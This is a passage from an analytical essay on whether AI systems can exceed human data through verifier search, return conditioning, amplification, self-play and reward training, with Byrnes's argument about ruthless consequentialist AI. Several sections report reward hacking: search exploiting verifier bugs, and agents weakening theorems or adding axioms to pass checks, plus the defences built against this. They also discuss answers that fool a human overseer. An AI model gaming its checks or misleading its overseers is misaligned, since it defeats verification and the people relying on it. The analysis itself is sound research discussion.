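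The goal is still in a file that people wrote, but here the agents also decide what to try. People who think agents will outcompete simpler designs can cite this work, just as sceptics can cite FunSearch.

### How a search exploits its verifier

According to *EvoMaestro* (2026), this family of methods requires solutions that people can express as programs and that a computer can score reliably enough. The scoring requirement is demanding because selection keeps any answer that scores well, even if it does so for a bad reason.

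Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is right, and 1 in 1,000 is wrong but passes the check. Ten out of every eleven accepted answers will then be wrong, however many the developer draws. If the check gives graded scores, a longer search can return a worse answer than a shorter one, even if the model has no aims. Suppose 1 answer in 100,000 exploits a bug and outscores every answer that doesn't. A search of 100 answers will include one of these about 0.1% of the time, but a search of a million will almost certainly return one as the best.

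AlphaEvolve's designers guarded against one such error, in which a matrix method that is only nearly right can pass as exact because computer arithmetic is approximate. Their evaluator rounds every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking. Similar errors are easy to miss. For example, a verifier that tests an inequality at a thousand points will accept a function that violates it only between them. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions.

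Agents that can edit files have more ways to cheat. Shirobokov and colleagues point out that their agents could weaken the theorem they have to prove, change a definition, or add an axiom. A separate program therefore compares every submission with a frozen copy of the task. This blocks all three tricks, but it can't help if the task omits something the researchers wanted, so they still have to review the task carefully before a run.

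### Asking for a success

People can also use a measure of success as a label. Decision Transformer (2021) is trained on records of behaviour to predict the next action, given the situation and the *return*, which is the total reward collected by the end. The user then asks for a high return, and the model produces the actions that usually went with high returns in the records. The training objective is still imitation. *RvS* (2021) applies the same idea to other outcomes, such as reaching a particular place.

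Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model does if it learns its data perfectly. Let β(a | s) be the share of the time that the people in the data took action a in situation s, and let g be the return the user asks for. By Bayes' rule, the model takes action a with probability

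$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s) \times \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

The model starts from what people did and gives more weight to actions that more often led to g. If nobody ever took an action, β is 0 and the model won't take it either.

Suppose people choose a good action 10% of the time and a bad action the other 90%. The good action wins 90% of the time and the bad action wins 10%. Each action then accounts for half of all wins, so a model that imitates these people, conditioned on winning, will choose each action half the time. It will win 50% of its games, compared with 18% in the data, but a system that maximised its chance of winning would always take the good action and win 90%.

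If no record contains the return that the user asks for, P(g | s) is 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. The network will still produce an action, because it accepts any number as a label, but the data put no constraint on what that action is. It may extrapolate sensibly from records with lower returns, though nothing guarantees this. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the model falls short of the requested return by at most

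$$\epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2$$

on average, where H is the number of steps and ε is the largest chance that an action has an unpredictable result. The data must contain the requested return with probability at least α from every starting point, and the request must fall as the model collects reward. As α approaches 0, the guarantee becomes worthless in any world with some randomness.

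Conditioning on a return works badly when outcomes are random, because the model can't distinguish good luck from good choices. Given a choice between a certain return of 0.99 and a lottery ticket that pays 1 with probability 0.01, a model asked for a return of 1 will always buy the ticket, because only ticket buyers in its training data got 1.

This problem disappears in a world without randomness, but learning from rare successes still takes a huge amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a game with two routes. The better route gives twice the reward per correct move, but the players in the data make the correct move there only 10% of the time, against 50% on the worse route. A middling total reward is therefore evidence that the player took the worse route. Only a total higher than the worse route can give is evidence of the better one, and in a game of H steps such totals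 occur in at most one in 10^(H/2) records, or one in ten billion for a game of 20 steps.

They also tested this with a point that moves around a plane and receives reward in a central region. When they surrounded the region with a ring of negative reward, random walks that reached the centre usually lost more in the ring than they gained in the centre, and neither return-conditioned method learned to get a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the centre, both did well, though not as well as a method that estimates the value of each step. Methods that estimate value can also join the first half of one record to the second half of another, which return-conditioned models generally can't do.

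Conditioning works best when the data are already good. On a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations, Decision Transformer beat every alternative it was compared with. A conditioned model can even outperform every person it learned from, if different people succeed in different situations and the model learns from the best record in each. But this rarely produces more than the lowest grade of novelty.

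Here the labels and the user's request specify the goal. If the labels come from a faulty measure and some people in the data scored highly by cheating, a request for a high score brings back their cheating. The model is less likely than a search to find a new way to cheat, since it mostly reweights what people did. The same approach works on text. For instance, a user can ask the model to continue a page presented as a prize-winning proof. Asking for a success beyond human ability is both unreliable and dangerous, because the model must guess what kind of author could have achieved it.

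### A person with many copies

Paul Christiano proposed *iterated amplification* for tasks where no program can score the answer and no record of success exists. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. A person can judge the designs badly now, or wait ten years to see how they turn out. With help, the person could split the question into parts, such as cost, usefulness and risks, and split those again.

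Let H be a person and X a model. Amplify^H(X) is the combination in which H receives a question, breaks it into smaller ones, has copies of X answer them, and puts the answers together. The next model learns to imitate the combination:

$$X_{n+1} = \text{Imitate}\big(\text{Amplify}^H(X_n)\big)$$

If five copies of X are a bit better than one, X₁ learns to give unaided the answers that H could give only with help. H then consults copies of X₁ in the next round, and so on. If every round worked perfectly and H always asked five questions, after ten rounds the model would stand in for a tree of consultations with nearly ten million people at the bottom. The model is imitating a demonstrator who keeps getting better, so it avoids the ceiling that a fixed set of human sources imposes.

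Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program took the place of the person. In one task, the model had to work out where an item ends up after a shuffle is repeated up to 63 times. The program split a question about 40 shuffles into two about 20, asking where the item goes after the first 20 and where it goes from there after another 20. Training ran continuously, starting from random answers. Nobody gave the model the right answer to a hard question, yet it learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

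The experiments show that the recursion can be stable, at least on problems that people already knew how to split. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. Errors could also accumulate. If H combines five answers that are each 99% reliable and can't spot the wrong ones, the result is 95% reliable. Reliability falls to 78% after a second level and 28% after a third.

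The main doubt is whether hard discoveries can be split into small enough pieces. Christiano and colleagues argue that the requirement is modest, since ten copies only have to do slightly better than one for training to make progress, and human organisations often outperform individuals. The splitting doesn't have to be efficient either, because the trained model can find its own shortcut to the same answers. But the discovery may be which pieces to use. Splitting the multiplication of two 2 × 2 matrices in the obvious way gives eight small multiplications. Strassen's method needs only seven because it multiplies sums of entries that nobody would ask for without already having the idea. A team of copies could split the search for such sums into millions of small trials and use a verifier to recognise success, but then it would mostly be doing what AlphaEvolve does.

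Amplification therefore seems well suited to combining known ideas in new ways, where each helper has one piece and the person knows roughly how the pieces fit. Using it to find new concepts assumes that enough ordinary reasoning will produce insight, which the 2018 experiments don't test.

Christiano and colleagues say the goal in this design is implicit in how the person divides questions and combines answers, which usually involves value judgments as well as facts. No scoring program specifies it. Only the person verifies the answers, so a convincing but wrong one can get into the combination, and the next model will learn to repeat it. As long as the model only imitates, training doesn't reward it for being convincing, so there is no systematic pressure towards answers that fool the person. But Christiano and colleagues expected that many important applications would instead use the combination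 to learn a reward and then train the model to maximise it. That would create that pressure. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version that keeps the imitation and also has the person and the copies together examine the model as it trains.

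## What training on reward adds

FunSearch kept its good answers in a database and never changed its language model. Reinforcement learning uses what a search finds to update the model's weights, so the next search starts from a better model. Researchers disagree about whether this gives language models abilities they lacked or only makes existing abilities more reliable. Much of the confidence that training on reward can produce something new comes from the board game Go.

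### Go with and without human games

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves, to predict what human experts played, and then improved it by reinforcement learning. It trained a second network, the value network, on games the program played against itself, to predict who would win from a given position. During a match, a tree search explored the more probable moves and used the value network to evaluate the resulting positions. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

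AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee became famous because it looked unlike human play. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. A program that drew its moves from a perfect imitator would therefore play it occasionally, but would have no way to favour it over the other rare moves, most of which are bad. The blogger katbailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value in self-play, and that another training run might never have explored such moves. But a move this rare isn't necessarily beyond people, since Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one AlphaGo lost.

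AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes a board position and produces a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result. Its weights start out random, and training repeats a loop:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
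2. It chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each option. These frequencies give a new set of move probabilities, π, which are usually much better than p.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, recorded as z = 1 or z = −1 from the point of view of the player to move.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The new network guides later games if it beats the current best one in more than 55% of 400 test games.

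Each simulation follows the moves with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where Q(a) is the average forecast after move a so far, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The second term steers the search towards moves that the network finds likely but the search has seldom tried. This could leave the program stuck with its own habits, so during self-play it also mixes random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the probabilities at the root of each search. Every move then has some chance of a trial.

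Apart from a small term that discourages large weights, the quantity that training minimises is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

The second part of AlphaGo Zero's training loss is an imitation penalty, but the network imitates moves chosen by its own search instead of a person's moves. It therefore learned by copying a stronger version of itself, much as in iterated amplification. In Go, however, the rules determine who won, so a plausible mistake loses games and later training can correct it.

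After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days over 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that Master had also beaten the world number one, Ke Jie.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from an online server. It was better at predicting people, naming the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for the self-play network. Yet when each network guided a search, the self-play program was winning within 24 hours of the start of its training. (The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of professional games. Its text favours the human-trained network, but its table shows a smaller error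 for the self-play one.)

This comparison shows that the knowledge that best predicts human moves differs from the knowledge that best guides a search. Both programs searched for winning moves, so it doesn't compare an imitator with a goal-directed agent. It also doesn't show that starting from human data is a handicap, because the human-trained network wasn't trained on reward afterwards. AlphaGo Master started on human games and was then trained on reward. Its rating was 4,858, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. Master also used hand-designed inputs, so its gap with Zero may have causes other than the human start. Starting on human games clearly didn't limit Master to human level, which is encouraging for developers who begin with human text.

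Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength still came from searching during play. Without search, its network was rated only 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher than their opponent wins 75% of the time.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned "ladders", capturing sequences that human beginners study early, only late in its training, so it didn't learn Go in the same order people do. The new variations are at least new combinations of moves, and Silver and colleagues describe some of its strategies as beyond the scope of traditional Go knowledge.

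However, Go is unusually well suited to training on reward. The program knew the rules perfectly and could simulate any line of play. Even a game between two random players has a winner, so the program could learn from the start.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, and Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, want to extend this approach to the real world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities competently. They doubt that imitation alone can reach superhuman intelligence across many important subjects, partly because developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. They also note that this data does not contain theorems and technologies that nobody has found yet.

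"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes data that an agent generates by acting as an alternative to human data, because it can improve as the agent does. The paper cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

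Silver and Sutton distinguish between rewards based on a person's advance judgment of an action and *grounded* rewards, which measure the action's consequences. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it will reject a good idea that sounds bad, and a system trained on those ratings will learn to avoid it. Someone who eats the cake can report that it was delicious. For a health assistant, the reward might combine heart rate and hours of sleep, with the user's satisfaction adjusting how much each counts. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from such signals over months or years, and to plan using a model of how their actions affect the world.

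They also argue from the history of ideas. A system trained to reason like people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained to reason like people 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People had to form hypotheses and run experiments to get past each way of thinking. They say that an agent without contact with the world becomes an echo chamber for existing knowledge.

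Silver and Sutton make a good argument for gathering new observations, but a weaker one for building systems that maximise something. An imitator can learn from an experiment if somebody runs it and writes up the results. An agent adds the ability to choose which experiment to run next, which may make discovery much faster. FunSearch used a scoring program as a grounded reward, in their sense, and shows that such feedback can help without an agent that learns over a lifetime. This doesn't refute their argument, which is about imitation alone.

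They concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that less human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also admit that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from simulators, where the reward is precise, to open-ended problems in the real world. They think that move is now close, because agents have begun to act in complex real-world settings, such as by operating a computer, and newer methods can solve open-ended reasoning problems.

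Silver has since left DeepMind to test this idea at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes the company as aiming for an "endlessly learning superintelligence". In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Kahn reported that by September it had hired six people with the title of cofounder. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II. These developments show investors' confidence but do not yet show that the method works outside games.

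### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Most developers of language models have taken a less radical route. They start with a base model and train it on problems whose answers a program can check. The usual method is to sample a group of answers to each problem, have the verifier score them, and compare each score with the average for its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

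Here r_i is the reward for answer i and G is the number of answers in the group. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive A and lowers the probability of those in answers with a negative A. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores, and some add a penalty for departing from the base model.)

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If two are correct, the average reward is −0.5, so each correct answer gets A = 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5 and each wrong one gets A = −0.5. If all eight are wrong, the average is −1 and every A is 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem, however close some of the answers came. It also learns nothing if all eight are correct.

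The method therefore depends on the model already succeeding occasionally. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight answers. If it solves the problem once in a thousand tries, the chance is 0.8%, and training on that problem usually teaches it nothing. Two equally bad Go players don't have this difficulty, because one of them still wins. The need for occasional success is a strong practical reason to begin with imitation, which gets a model to that point.

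A verifier that checks only the final answer doesn't identify which steps were responsible for the result. A sound argument and a lucky guess get the same reward, and that reward applies equally to every token in the answer. As with selection among samples, training also reinforces answers that pass the check for a bad reason.

### Does this create ability?

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared the pass@k scores of models before and after reward training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up when given many. Yue's group concluded that reward training mainly makes a model more efficient at finding lines of reasoning that were already available to it.

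A small example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the easy one 10% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. After training, the model solves the easy one 90% of the time and never solves the hard one. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only one.

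Pass@k can make a base model look better than it is. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use for these tests, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have about a 23% chance of including the right answer to a given problem. Language models don't guess evenly across that range, so their chance of a lucky answer may differ, but a correct final number in one of 256 attempts is weak evidence that a model can reason its way to it.

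Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, defend the view that training on reward creates new capabilities. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.002$$

If training raises each step to 70%, the probability becomes

$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

The steps are now a little over twice as reliable, and complete solutions are about 70 times as common. A problem that the model almost never solved now takes it a handful of attempts.

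To test this, Wang and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on four made-up symbolic systems, using only single-operation problems. In one system, each state consists of three letters, and combining two states means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. So A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. Another system used moves of a Rubik's cube, and a third used knitting instructions that cancel when one follows its opposite. Each system had 3,200 training problems. After 100 training steps, the models attempted 800 new problems that chained two to five operations.

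After training, the models solved 22.6% of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the chains grew longer, as the argument predicts. A model's accuracy on whole problems also correlated with the product of its accuracies on the separate steps, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

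After training on reward, Llama and Gemma models often improved where they had been weak but lost accuracy on operations they had previously mastered. Qwen models lost much less. Training maximised the average reward, so gains in one skill could make up for losses in another.

These results are more compatible with Yue's than they may seem. A model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem will fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, so a problem it can solve can look impossible. With 2,000 attempts, the same model would succeed at least once 99% of the time. Yue's group could say that the model had the ability all along, while Wang and colleagues could say that an ability doesn't count if nobody can use it in practice.

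The dispute becomes substantive for longer chains. With 20 steps, the same improvement raises the chance of success from about 1 in 29 billion to 1 in 1,250. No one could draw enough samples from the untrained model to match that, unless a verifier could check each step. More reliable steps can therefore make a solution practical to find for the first time.

The implications for real discovery are less clear. The test problems spelled out which operations to perform, but someone looking for a new proof has to decide which steps to take, and usually has no separate exercises for practising them. Most of the starting models had also been instruction-tuned, so they were not strictly base models. The experiment is good evidence that reward training on familiar steps can make new combinations of them reliable, but it has little bearing on new concepts.

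### Is it only sharpening?

Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the chess models) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find where the improvement came from, they changed how the original base model produced its answers, without retraining it, and measured how much of the gain they could recover.

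Their first attempt used *power sampling*, which makes a model favour whole answers that it finds probable. It gives each answer a weight proportional to its probability raised to a power, here the fourth:

$$p(\text{answer})^4$$

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which works one token at a time. Suppose 60% of a model's answers begin with X and then split evenly among ten continuations, while 40% begin with Y and always continue the same way. At a temperature of 0.25, the model begins with X 84% of the time. But the Y answer has probability 0.4 and each X answer only 0.06, so power sampling picks the Y answer over 99% of the time. A program can't list every possible answer to a real problem, so it approximates power sampling by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft and tending to keep changes that make the whole answer more probable.

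On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, earlier work had found that power sampling came close to reward training, but Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. Power sampling raised the base model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the reward-trained model. The number of problems the base model solved at least once in eight tries fell from 408 to 400, so power sampling seems to have made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

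On the AIME, power sampling brought no reliable gain. It scored 13.8% on the 2025 problems, compared with 13.3% for taking the most probable token at every step. On the 2022–2024 problems it did no better than ordinary sampling. It also made the model repeat itself more often and left more responses without a final answer. Zhang and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens and tested one configuration, so a better sampler might do more. These results count against the idea that reward training merely makes a model produce the outputs it already gave the highest probability. They leave open the possibility that training raises the probability of good answers that were possible but unlikely under the base model.

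### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

The next experiment sampled tokens from the base model, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, given the same text so far. They differed at about 4% of positions, yet this hybrid scored 18.4% on the AIME problems, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 86% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

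In a long answer, 4% of the tokens amounts to many decisions, though the paper's subtitle refers to "a few decisions". In a sample of 38 successful responses, the trained model supplied about 250 tokens per response, and each one affected what the base model wrote after it. The hybrid's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's and almost as long as the trained model's.

Some of the effect came from the first word. The trained model almost always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%, a rise equal to 35% of the gain from training. "Alright" plausibly works like the labels in return-conditioned models. It would then require no new skill, only prompt the kind of text in which careful reasoning follows such an opening.

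Later choices mattered more, adding another 5.2 percentage points with the same opening. When the hybrid used the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement, it reached only 14.7%, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's particular choices rather than from less random sampling.

Those choices were hard to reduce to a rule. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, often just before checking its work. In one case, it added two totals and then checked whether it had counted something twice. But when Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. Forcing pauses after an "Alright" opening reduced accuracy to 0.3%. In the successful responses they examined, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and fewer than 3% were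 such openings or reflective words.

The base model's uncertainty predicted well where training had changed the token probabilities most, but picking the right token at those points was harder. Training seems to have improved the model's judgment about what to do at each point in a particular problem, and a developer can't get the same result by telling it to reflect more.

The hybrid also did well when given many attempts. These figures come from a separate, larger run, so the single-attempt figures differ slightly from those above.

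| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The first two columns reproduce Yue's finding, since the trained model's lead has gone by 256 attempts, but the hybrid is still ahead. This may be partly because its responses are more varied than the trained model's. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, the trained model 3.2 and the hybrid 9.7. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing one model or the other for each whole response, mostly the trained one, to match the hybrid's accuracy on a single attempt. That mixture solved only 61.5% of problems in 256 attempts, so mixing the models within a response was important.

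The hybrid's advantage over the trained model at 256 attempts is statistically significant, but its advantage over the base model is not quite. The comparison also favours the hybrid in one respect, because it runs both models for every token and so uses more computing power per attempt.

This weakens one inference from Yue's result. A trained model that solves no more problems than its base model in 256 attempts may still have learned something useful that is hidden by its narrower range of answers. But Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that their experiment doesn't show that training created lines of reasoning the base model could never produce, and no finite number of attempts could show this.

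### Longer training and larger models

All of this evidence comes from small models with fairly short training. Wang and colleagues used 100 steps. The Qwen model's run lasted 460 steps, each with eight answers to each of 128 problems, or about 470,000 answers in total. AlphaProof generated over 200 times as many proofs. Frontier systems have far more parameters and reward training, so figures such as 90.5% and 4% may not apply to them.

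Some of this reasoning also applies to larger models. If the verifier gives no partial credit, a model of any size learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, though a stronger base model will have fewer problems where this happens. The chances of getting each step right also multiply across a chain of steps for models of any size, so making each step more reliable helps more on longer tasks. If anything, this should make reward training more valuable for frontier systems, which people use for longer work.

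Evidence on longer runs is thinner. The Qwen model's accuracy on its training problems rose from 7% to 41% in the first 50 steps and levelled off at 50–54% after about 150, with little gain over the last 300. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what models can reason about. Zhang and colleagues cite that paper as one side of an unsettled debate, but their own test of a model with 8 billion parameters fits the sceptical pattern. After training, the model led its base model by over 8 percentage points when each had one attempt and trailed it by 1.5 points when each had 256.

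A plateau on a fixed set of problems doesn't show that longer training is useless, because a model learns little from problems that it always or never solves. With new problems that it solves some of the time, it could keep improving at individual steps and so complete longer chains of them. Success on those chains could then prepare it for still longer ones. AlphaGo Zero always had practice at the right level because it played against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. A mathematical proof checker is as reliable as the rules of Go, but someone still has to supply problems of the right difficulty.

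## Whether open-ended discovery can be learned by imitation

Unlike a program that plays Go against itself, scientists have to find their own problems, and they build each new field on concepts that somebody had to invent first. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designs that resemble the brain, argues that imitation can't produce a system that keeps finding new problems and inventing new concepts.

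### The either-or argument

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes presents the argument as a conversation with an imaginary optimist. It starts from the claim that there are only two ways in practice for a system to achieve impressive feats, such as inventing scientific paradigms or running innovative companies for years. The system can copy what skilled people would do, or it can have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them. Byrnes calls the second consequentialism.

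Byrnes believes that language models today get almost all their abilities from imitation. If that continues, they will never get far past human data, and some other kind of AI eventually will. If developers do get language models far past human data, it will be by making them consequentialist. In both cases superintelligence comes from a system that pursues outcomes, and Byrnes expects such a system to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

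To show what "far past" means, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of AIs in a box with a virtual world to live in, then opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years to look for new sciences and technologies. Humanity has passed a test like this, since we developed mathematics and industry without outside help, using brains of much the same design as 30,000 years ago. Byrnes thinks language models as we know them would fail.

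This test is very demanding. Real AI systems have people to correct them and laboratories to work with, so a system could fail in the box and still discover a great deal outside it. One participant in a later discussion with Byrnes suggested that even automating AI research might require few new concepts, because the relevant fields are already well developed.

There may also be more than two explanations. When commenters raised this, Byrnes granted that conventional programming can achieve impressive things, but doubted that it leads to superintelligence, and said that any other promising approach would already have attracted many researchers. That is a reasonable guess about the field, but it doesn't rule out a third explanation. One commenter pointed out that people learn from all kinds of surprising observations, which is neither copying nor obviously a search for a desired outcome.

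FunSearch is also hard to classify, because it searched for high scores even though no part of it had desires about the world. Byrnes could call the whole loop consequentialist, but the category would then include systems much less worrying than the agents Byrnes has in mind. Each kind of system would then need a separate argument that its consequentialism leads to ruthlessness.

### Copying someone who is learning

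The claim that imitators can't get far past human data rests on a narrower claim about learning. Suppose Joe spends a month studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe before the month and Joe after it, but not the learning in between, at least not well enough to apply it to a subject nobody has written about. A model that read the diaries of 1,000 such students would learn category theory, along with the usual beginners' misconceptions, but not how to make sense of an entirely new field.

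Byrnes makes the same point with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go using AlphaGo Zero's method. In his example, developers train AlphaZero to a chess rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and stop. They then train a transformer on records of AlphaZero's progress from beginner to 2500, freeze the transformer's weights, and let it continue the sequence. Byrnes is confident that the transformer would not reach 3500, as AlphaZero could have done with millions more games.

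It is easy to copy AlphaZero as it stands at any one moment but hard to copy its improvement, because AlphaZero improves by repeatedly changing its weights, and the transformer's weights no longer change. The transformer would have to run a second learning algorithm for millions of steps using only its *activations*, the temporary values that a network computes while it processes an input. Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a few steps of learning, which is why a model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

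Byrnes concedes that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power, able to consider every possible program, would work out how AlphaZero learns and keep improving. The obstacle is therefore what a transformer of practical size can do with frozen weights, rather than the imitation objective itself. Some critics said that Byrnes should have aimed the argument at transformers instead of imitation. Others suggested a network with a very large internal memory that it updates as it runs. Byrnes agreed that such a memory could in principle serve as another system's weights, but doubted that training would ever find the right way to update it, or that anyone could afford to run the resulting system.

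Researchers have trained transformers on the histories of reinforcement learning agents as they improve, to try to teach the models to improve in the same way. Byrnes is unconvinced by the results, because a model may copy the best strategy in the records without learning how the agent found it. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video game boss can then do it in five minutes, but has only learned how to beat that boss. A better experiment would be to cut off the records while the agent was still improving, then check whether the model outperforms everything in them. Byrnes knows of no experiment in which a model has done this.

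One commenter reported that, on a tiny problem, a small recurrent network trained to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines over 50 steps kept learning properly up to step 100. This shows that an imitator can absorb a simple learning rule and run it for longer than it was shown. However, this rule fits in one line, unlike AlphaZero's.

### A textbook on an unknown subject

Another of Byrnes's thought experiments tests whether a model can learn a new field by reading about it. Developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and ask hard questions whose answers aren't in the books. Byrnes predicts the model will fail.

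This is difficult because the concepts build on one another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. A transformer processes its context through a fixed number of layers before it produces each token, and each layer can build only on the ones below. If understanding eigenvectors takes more successive steps than there are layers, the model can't reach that understanding before it produces a token. A student who spends weeks on the same books doesn't have this problem, because the student remembers what they have learned and can keep building on it.

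One reply is that the model can write notes. Every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million steps in succession. Byrnes answers that the notes are just more textbook text, which the model has to understand from scratch each time it produces a token. If a passage could explain eigenvectors to it that quickly, he argues, a good textbook could have included it.

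An optimist in the discussion also argued that stored activations can serve the same purpose as updated weights. A transformer keeps some of the activations it computed for earlier tokens and uses them when it processes later ones. After writing a clear explanation of matrices, it could store a compact representation of the idea and retrieve it when the idea came up again. Byrnes replied that the fourth layer, for example, can use only what the first three layers computed from earlier text. Results from the top layers reach the lower layers only through the words the model writes. The optimist agreed but thought that words might be enough, since reward training could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own lower layers. The optimist also agreed that current models are bad at this.

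Byrnes's point about layers is correct, but it doesn't settle the matter. Someone following a long proof needs to understand only a few earlier lines at a time, and notes might break a new subject into steps that are each small enough. Byrnes doubts this, and compares the process to a series of capable adults from a century before linear algebra, each of whom works for one hour, leaves notes for the next and never returns. Byrnes thinks they would never invent linear algebra, however many there were, because each would need more than an hour to absorb the notes. But an hour of human reading may be a poor guide to what a large network can do with a book, so the comparison mostly restates the disagreement.

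### Models that lack an idea

Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. The closest evidence comes from "vintage" language models, which developers train only on text from before a certain date.

In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when digital computers did not yet exist. To test whether such models could learn to program, they showed a series of them a few Python functions, then gave each model 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size.

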